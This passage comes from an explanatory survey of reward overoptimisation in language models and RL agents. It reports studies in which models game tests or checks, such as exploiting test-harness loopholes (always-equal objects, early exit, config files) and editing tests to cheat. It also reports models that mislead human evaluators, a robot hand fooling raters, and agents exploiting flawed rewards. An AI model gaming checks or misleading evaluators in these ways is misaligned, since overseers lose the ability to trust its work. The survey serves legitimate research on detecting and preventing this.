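| 20 | 1.3 billion | 0.47 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 (break-even) | 1.78 |
| 148 | out of reach | – | 0 (break-even) |

With best-of-n, a developer who overshoots the peak wastes computation and loses a little quality, but would need 200 billion samples per prompt to end up worse than the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can reach that point more easily. In the runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, quality falls back to the reference policy's level after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

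Past the break-even point, both formulas give average gold scores that fall without limit. But a policy's average score can't be lower than the score of its worst response, so the formulas must be wrong somewhere, at least for a gold model with bounded scores. The founding experiment is therefore weaker evidence about when the result becomes worse than no optimisation at all, though it is good evidence that more optimisation can do harm.

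### Why KL divergence doesn't compare the two methods fairly

The two methods increase KL divergence at very different rates, so comparing them at 10 nats in the table does not show that reinforcement learning is safer. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its divergence grows slowly. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so changes accumulate, including changes that affect neither reward. For example, a model that drifted from British to American spelling would increase its KL divergence without its answers getting better or worse.

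Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. The methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but then reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a useful scale within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. OpenAI reports that true reward in its reinforcement learning runs typically began to fall after a KL divergence of around 10 nats.

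Another problem with the best-of-n figures is that Gao's team calculated them as if log n − (n − 1)/n were the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The difference can be large when there are few possible responses. In Gans's three-response example, no policy can be more than 3.9 nats from the reference policy, but the expression gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

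### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every proxy size, with only *b* shrinking as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, so a modest reduction in *b* moves it a lot. In the illustrative case, reducing *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. The same proportional cut for best-of-n, from 0.2 to 0.15, moves the peak only from 6.25 nats to 11 and raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.67.

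More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Proxies trained on fewer were barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Going over the same data repeatedly didn't fix this. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693 on this task. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss withstood optimisation equally well, however they had reached that loss.

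The size of the policy made less difference than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Two sizes are too few to rule out that more capable models find a proxy's flaws sooner, and today's models are far more capable than either.

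### How the peak grows with the amount of data

Gao's team found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one and tested it with newer models. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the policy can move at most K nats from the reference policy and the proxy comes from M comparisons, then the gain in average true reward is at most

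σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The minimum combines two limits. A policy that moves K nats can raise the average of a bell curve by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with access to every true reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, which on average is no more than about √(2 log 2pM) standard deviations above the mean.

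The formula also implies a limit on how much optimisation is worth doing. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to one in a thousand, the second part is 6.4 nats. Moving the policy further than that does not raise the guaranteed ceiling and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of these comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached for any n up to 8,192. This peak gain grew linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while a linear fit in M explained 57 per cent. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

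The returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. By the fitted law, repeating that improvement would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0 per cent, and would imply 150 million. The square root fitted the larger proxies better, but the experiment covers too narrow a range to support either extrapolation.

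The test also departs from the theory, in which a comparison carries no information about any response outside the pair. The proxies were trained on one set of prompts and tested on new responses to different prompts, so all of their success came from generalisation, which the theory represents only by the single number p. The law may describe the data well for reasons other than those in the proof. Aouad and colleagues also left human preferences and actual policy training for later work. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 responses they already had, so their optimised policy could not produce new ones.

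### Four possible curves

Under best-of-n, a single function determines which of the four shapes listed by Khalaf and colleagues true reward follows. Rank every response of the reference policy by proxy reward, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The highest-ranked of n samples falls at percentile u with density n × u^(n−1), so the average true reward after selection is

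V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight shifts towards u = 1. At n = 64, nearly half of all selected responses come from the top 1 per cent.

| Q(u) from the lowest to the highest proxy reward | True reward as n increases |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Steady improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Rise followed by a fall |
| Falls, then rises | Fall followed by a rise |
| Falls throughout | Decline from the start |

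In the two middle rows, the first phase can disappear. For example, if Q starts to fall at a low enough percentile, even the better of two samples is worse on average than a single sample.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that V can't have more turning points than Q. The theorem by Khalaf's team lacks this condition. In the four-response counterexample to that theorem, Q and V both rise, fall and rise again.

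True reward can decline even when the proxy misranks only a few of the responses it scores highest. Suppose that Q(u) equals u up to the 95th percentile and then falls in a straight line to zero. The proxy then ranks the lowest-scoring 95 per cent of responses perfectly. The average true reward is 0.475 for a single sample. With best-of-n, it peaks at 0.72 when n = 6, drops below the single-sample average from n = 31, and reaches 0.28 at n = 64.

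Khalaf and colleagues also ran a gold-model experiment, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Their proxies had only 44 million parameters, and in some runs a quarter of the training labels were wrong. They could find the best n when true reward rose and then fell, but when a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

### How often the curve turns down when answers are checkable

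Some tasks don't need a gold model because a program can check the answer. Gui and colleagues used such tasks to see how often best-of-n sampling harms real systems. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. Declines were rare, and every one occurred in programming.

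They then generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections and scored them with four reward models. In the normal format, where the reward model reads both the question and the answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline. There was one clear failure when they hid the question from the reward model, with accuracy on the harder collection peaking at n = 4 and falling 6 percentage points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a notice that it was missing largely removed the problem, which suggests that the failure came more from the unusual input format than from the lack of information.

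These results are relevant to ordinary use because few products draw more than 256 samples per answer. Within that range, best-of-n with a modern reward model usually kept improving or levelled off. The results don't exclude a decline at higher n, where rarer flaws would start to matter. Some experiments also found a decline at lower n. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested best-of-n on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with n up to 48. Accuracy fell while the score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model kept rising.

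### Decline without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the exact solution to KL-penalised optimisation, in which the new policy π multiplies each response's original probability by exp(t × reward). Solving for the reward gives

reward(y) = (1/t) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant,

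and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training can therefore adjust π until these log ratios fit people's choices. The proxy reward still exists, but only implicitly, inside the policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation occurs even when nothing searches for responses that a fixed reward model overrates. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each model they varied how far it could move from the reference policy. As a stand-in for true reward, they asked GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with human-written ones.

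Win rates rose and then fell with KL divergence under all three methods. When the limit on divergence was loose, models often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that many different policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some of those policies write bad summaries.

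Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, although nobody had trained a reward model. A quadratic in d, the form Gao's team used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump but provide little evidence about its exact shape. A model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences was almost useless for predicting its win rate, so a developer couldn't have used it to decide when to stop training.

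### Two training runs from 2026, one with a clear decline

A newer kind of proxy is the rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics and measured true reward, the gold score, with a separate benchmark of questions unlike those in training. On medical questions the gold score peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. By step 600 the gold score was about 28 per cent, 44 points below the proxy score. On science questions the gold score fell much further, dropping 22 points from its peak.

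In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with ordinary reward models and mostly didn't find it. They trained small policies from the Qwen and Llama families against proxies from both families. Their gold score was the average of two larger reward models, which ranked 91 per cent of pairs the same way. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

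Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. In single runs with other settings, the gold score fell by 0.07 under a weaker penalty and by less than 0.01 under stronger ones. This is only weak support for their explanation, since 0.07 is within the range they report overall. A longer run might also have given a different result.

The gold score plateaued even though some behaviour changed greatly. Before optimisation, the Llama policy answered 35 per cent of a set of plain factual questions correctly. After training against the Llama proxy, it answered 2 per cent correctly and left 98 per cent unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy instead invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in at least 97 per cent of tests, up from 83 and 95 per cent for the starting models. The gold score was an average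 over general prompts, few of which had this form. A policy can therefore stop improving on average while becoming useless for a particular purpose.

### Watching the correlation during training

Most of these experiments record average rewards. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, also tracked the correlation between proxy and true reward across individual responses during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The true reward, which was not used in training, was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

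Average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. Sahoo and Shenk calculated the correlation over a moving window of 128 responses. It stayed near zero, often dipping below it, and ended at −0.020. They are right not to interpret that as a negative relationship, because chance alone moves a correlation over 128 responses by about 0.09. On a separate test of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7 per cent.

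Under the covariance formula from Gans's example, a correlation of zero should leave true reward unchanged. Accuracy could still collapse because true reward counted a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a missing answer as 0, and the trained model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90 per cent to 11 per cent. Before training, 50 per cent of answers were right and 40 per cent wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards about 7 per cent were right and 4 per cent wrong, for an average of 0.03. Optimisation therefore changed little if a missing answer is neutral, but did serious harm if it counts as a failure.

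Accuracy was already falling at the three early checkpoints, which used a smaller set of 84 questions.

| Training step | Reported KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The values in the KL column are probably averages per token (roughly, per word) rather than per response, unless much of the fall in accuracy is chance. If a policy's divergence from the reference policy were 0.0073 nats per response, Pinsker's inequality would limit the fall to 6 percentage points, which is less than the fall reported.

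This is poor evidence that a good proxy eventually turns bad, because this proxy was flawed from the start. Even before training, responses that scored higher on a similar measure of legal style were slightly less likely to be correct. The set-up may also have caused part of the collapse. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end, but the software cut responses off at 256 tokens and the proxy rewarded more words than would fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses may have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk, who ran the experiment only once, say that retesting the trained model with a higher limit would settle whether it had learned to avoid answering.

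## Experiments with agents in games and simulators

In a game or simulator, a program can calculate the true reward exactly, so researchers don't have to rely on a gold reward model. For example, the designer of a traffic simulation can base the true reward on commute times, record them throughout training, and reward the agent for a proxy instead.

### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared.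 Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

This case shows a wide gap between proxy and true reward at the end of training. It doesn't show the true reward rising and then falling, because OpenAI didn't report how well the agent raced during training. The agent may have raced well before it found the lagoon, or it may never have raced at all.

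*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the boat race on a small grid and adds a true reward, hidden from the agent, equal to clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement. The proxy reward gives 3 points each time the boat enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and subtracts 1 point per step. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much proxy reward as driving round the track.

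In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a text version of this race. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the game and earned a proxy reward of 24 and a true reward of 48. The proxy therefore did not favour the back-and-forth trick over proper laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the trained models' behaviour to poor exploration, since they found the trick at once and never tried a lap. This was not overoptimisation, because the same models had done badly on both rewards before training, so the proxy failed to help them but did not undo any early success.

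### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of how failures caused by flawed proxy rewards depend on an agent's capability. Its experiments used nine such proxies across four environments.

| Environment | What the true reward values | Flaws in the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic with some self-driving cars | Short commutes and smooth driving | Penalises acceleration too little; penalises lane changes too little; uses average speed instead of commute time; measures speed only near a merge |
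| Government response to COVID-19 | Low health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight; ignores political cost |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Doing well in the game while moving smoothly | Gives smooth movement too little weight; adds a penalty for shooting |
| Insulin dosing for diabetes | Low expected cost to the patient | Uses health risk instead of cost |

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts flawed proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity from the one that matters, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area.

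The researchers varied the agent's capability in four ways, mainly by changing the size of its neural network. In Riverraid they also varied training time. In the traffic simulator they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration more or less coarsely, which changed how precisely it could drive. In the COVID-19 simulator they changed how many people the government tested, which gave the agent a noisier or clearer view of the epidemic.

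With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In the COVID-19 simulator, for example, larger networks trained on a proxy that left out political cost imposed restrictions earlier, before infections had visibly risen. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might struggle to justify them with so little sign of an epidemic.

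Results for the other measures of capability varied in strength. In Riverraid, proxy and true reward rose together early in training, then true reward fell as proxy reward kept rising. The boat race did not show this full pattern. Finer control in the traffic simulator lowered true reward but left proxy reward about the same. More testing in the COVID-19 simulator lowered true reward only slightly.

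Pan and colleagues chose the nine flaws they tested, so "five out of nine" is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Another team could have picked nine that all caused declines or nine that caused none. Karwowski and colleagues avoided this choice by using random rewards, but those resemble real proxies even less. Pan and colleagues also compared stronger agents with weaker ones. Their results show that additional capability did harm, but not whether the strongest agent did worse than an untrained one.

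### The car that stopped merging

The traffic example shows how a sensible proxy can come to reward the wrong behaviour. A self-driving car must merge from a ramp onto a highway, where a standard model of human driving controls the other cars. The agent observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars and chooses its own car's acceleration. The true reward favours a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed.

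Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 6 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, the others have to slow down to let it in. All ten then travel at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20 and every commute takes 300 seconds.

If the tenth car instead stops on the ramp, the other nine can travel at 30 metres per second. Average speed rises to 27, even counting the stationary car as zero, so this outcome earns a higher proxy reward. The nine moving cars finish in 200 seconds. If the tenth is stuck for half an hour, the average commute is 360 seconds, worse than before. However long the stationary car waits, it lowers average speed by only a limited amount, but every extra minute raises the average commute.

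In the experiment, smaller networks merged their car into traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The proxy fails only once the agent stops the car.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

In four of the five cases of decline, true reward dropped sharply at some level of capability rather than gradually. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. In the traffic example, there is little middle ground between merging and parking, so the strategy switches abruptly from one to the other at some network size.

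This makes it unsafe to extrapolate from weaker agents. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merge normally at every size, and extrapolating from those results would have led them to expect a larger network to merge too, perhaps more smoothly. Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have been enough either, because Pan and colleagues found that true reward could fall even when the two were positively correlated.

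The Polynomaly benchmark tests whether a detector can tell from an agent's behaviour that optimising a proxy reward has led it to behave badly. The detector is given one policy that people already trust and a second of unknown quality, and has to decide whether the second is behaving badly. The detectors built for the benchmark compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to different actions, and flagged the unknown policy if the difference was large.

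Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best scores were close to 90 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The method also has a basic weakness, because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better. A developer with no access to the true reward would have trouble telling an improvement from an exploit.

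### A programming agent with hidden tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set, and the true reward was the share passed in a complete set not used in training. The incomplete tests also had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the testing software works.

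For a model with 14 billion parameters, the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

Outright cheating doesn't explain the start of this decline. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the complete tests. Hacks did not reach a sustained 25 per cent of solutions until about step 164, more than 60 steps after the peak. In between, the model increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests and only some of the complete ones, so a developer watching for blatant hacks would have noticed the problem late.

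The two stages also need different fixes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed score, which needs a better reward, from bugs in the environment that let an agent avoid the task, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Incomplete tests are a flawed score, like the points in the boat race. The three loopholes are closer to bugs, and closing them would not make the tests complete.

Beigi and colleagues' method was more successful than the Polynomaly detectors at giving advance warning. At regular points in training, they showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. The share of cases in which the model clearly answered all three questions passed 35 per cent around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

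The answers helped predict later hacking even while the model seemed to behave well. When it hacked less than 5 per cent of the time but scored high on the questions, its hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when it already hacked 15 to 30 per cent of the time but scored low. The researchers had planted the loopholes and knew which hacks to show, so the questions may be much less useful for a loophole nobody has thought of.

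Switching from the proxy to the true reward at step 180 cut hacking from 40 per cent to 3 per cent, but the model could still explain the hacks. When the researchers restored the proxy 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. A model that has stopped exploiting a flaw may therefore start again far sooner than a new model would discover the flaw.

### Does greater capability make the problem worse?

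In this experiment too, the hack rate rose with model size. By the end of training, it was 8 per cent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent for the 7-billion model and 65 per cent for the 14-billion model. Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as threshold-like, although three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep slope. The results fit the view in the survey by Wang and colleagues that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable.

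Models do not always learn to exploit a flawed proxy reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small program with a test. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by editing the test or changing the puzzle's numbers. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately, so they knew the true reward exactly. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although the same loopholes were open to them.

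Khalifa's team then took models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 per cent were cheats. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated in 96 per cent of the final tests, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama family still hardly ever cheated. The 7-billion-parameter model also hardly ever cheated when the team removed the cheats from the examples before training it. The few cheating examples seem to have made the exploit common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce.

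Capability can also help an agent do the real task. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on tests they could see and tests they could not. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though even the strongest still had one. Khalifa and colleagues noticed something similar in o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. A stronger model needs exploits less when it can do the work honestly, but it is also better at finding them. Which effect is larger seems to depend on whether the task or the exploit is harder.

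### When weaker models do predict stronger ones

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show that extrapolating from small models can work in some conditions. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when hacks made up at least half of a model's attempts. The timing varied considerably, even between runs with identical settings. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that level sooner.

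The researchers then fitted a simple statistical simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The simulator tracks how often the model solves, hacks or fails each problem, and how each round of training changes those frequencies. It predicted when hacking would typically begin in a model with 4 billion parameters with an error of 11.3 per cent, across eight training set-ups that were not used to fit it. Estimates from five actual runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5 per cent, because the onset of hacking varies widely between runs.

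The method needs a known loophole, smaller models that already exploit it, and an automatic way to recognise hacks. The smaller networks in the traffic simulator merged normally, so a simulator trained on their runs would have had no examples of parking to learn from.

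## Evidence from human raters, schools and hospitals

No program can calculate whether a summary is good or whether a child can read. People have to judge outcomes like these, and their judgement can be wrong. Optimising the reward can then make outcomes worse, either because a reward model misrepresents what people think or because people think well of something bad.

### Summaries that raters came to dislike

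Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested the first possibility in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two years before Gao's team used a gold model. Hired raters chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post in about 47,000 comparisons, which the team used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. The team then optimised several policies against this model, varying the KL penalty, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written of their own posts.

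Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell while the predictions kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues describe the reward model as having become "anti-correlated with human preferences". That correlation is across policies optimised to different degrees, so it doesn't mean that the reward model ranked two summaries from the same policy in the wrong order.

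In a separate test of the project's larger, final models, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with raters on 70 per cent of pairs of summaries from a model that had only imitated human-written ones. Its agreement fell to 62 per cent on pairs from the policy optimised against it. Raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 71 to about 60 per cent, so the reward model still agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did. Both figures probably fell because the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart.

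OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an article about the same project, reports that summary quality peaked when the predicted reward was about equal to the 99th percentile for human-written summaries. Beyond that point, the policy was earning scores that almost no human-written summary had received.

The collapse came very late in optimisation. The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries Stiennon and colleagues published was about 250 nats from its starting point. The final models, trained against an improved reward model, were only 14 and 18 nats away, and raters preferred their summaries to the human-written ones about 70 and 61 per cent of the time, respectively. The published curve has error bars, but Stiennon and colleagues don't state how many comparisons each point is based on, so the experiment is better evidence that a peak exists than of where it is.

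At 250 nats, the summaries were bizarre. In one post, a 28-year-old man wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended by demanding a change of "policy". Other summaries repeated the same odd phrases and often ended with a misspelt plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts, but they were so bad that the policy had almost certainly passed its break-even point.

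The cries for help probably came from a small error. About two thirds of the posts in the data concerned relationships, and these often ended by asking for advice. Stiennon and colleagues tested a later reward model of the same size on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a human-written summary raised the score this model gave it in about 66 per cent of cases. With the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the addition raised the score in only about 25 per cent of cases.

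Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to optimise ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. The experiment also supports Gao's warning about KL divergence. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average proxy reward, raters judged their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

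### When approval is the proxy

The raters could see that the collapsed summaries were bad, so asking them again would have exposed the problem. Asking again doesn't help if the raters are mistaken. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were mediocre, and the trained models reflected those marks.

For the 2020 study, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, trained them and gave them regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The contractors still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Correcting for length reduced the rate at which the larger model's summaries were preferred from 70 to 65 per cent. Whether the five points due to length were a real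 improvement depends on how much detail a reader wants.

A simulated robot hand is a clearer case of mistaken approval. It was trained to grasp a ball using the method from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, in which raters compare short video clips of an agent. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the raters as if it were holding the ball.

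The reward model had learned the raters' opinion correctly, so collecting more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced their mistake. A second camera would have revealed it. Fresh comparisons can help when the error is in the reward model. A forum post, *On learning to summarize*, quotes a warning from the 2017 paper that training the reward model only on comparisons collected in advance "can lead to bizarre behavior". A commenter on the post suggests that the 2017 agents were vulnerable because they had no KL penalty.

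The hand example is an anecdote, with no measurements of how approval and success changed during training. An untrained hand can't grasp a ball either, so the true reward could hardly have fallen. Training on the raters' approval didn't teach the hand to grasp the ball, though the raters thought it had.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in language models, using tasks with known answers. They used two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators judged whether each answer or program was correct, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after reinforcement learning.

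The study used 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers optimised proxies for these evaluators' approval. For reading, they used two reward models trained on other people's judgements, one on ratings of similar arguments and one on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. This proxy's correlation with human judgement was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgements.

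| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 for each task, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

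After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set and failed the evaluator's first test.

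The evaluators had become worse at recognising right answers as well as wrong ones. In the second row of the table, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed the same, wrongly approved answers increased by 10.8 points and wrongly rejected ones by 4.8.

Whether true reward fell depends on whether the system is meant to give correct answers or to help its users reach the right conclusion. The share of correct answers stayed about level while approval rose, but users reached the right conclusion less often than at the start in all three cases. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

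Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed proxies, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the models more misleading.

### A dispute over the set-up

The proxies used in the reading task may have been far worse than any a developer would normally use. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passage. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

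The model being trained received little more of each passage, because the software cut the text from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. When Chandna's team used GPT-4o to check which questions were still answerable, it classified 86 to 88 per cent as unanswerable. The team reported that accuracy in the general-comparison setting was about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after, when guessing would give 50. The model therefore had almost no accuracy above chance to lose, and the shortened passages gave it little opportunity to improve.

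Chandna and colleagues reran that setting with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as proxy reward increased. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They conclude that access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement.

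They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other reading setting. Their criticism also applies less to the programming result, because the software cut off only about a third of the problem statements. However, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has affected released systems trained on user feedback.

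The original experiment therefore shows that people with little time can be misled by a model trained to sound right, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, at least for reading. Participants also had three minutes for a passage that most adults would take about a quarter of an hour to read.

### School tests

Schools and hospitals have been judged by proxies for much longer than language models have, and in some cases researchers also have an independent measure of the outcome. For American schools, this measure is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to samples of pupils. Schools have little reason to prepare for it because it carries no rewards or penalties.

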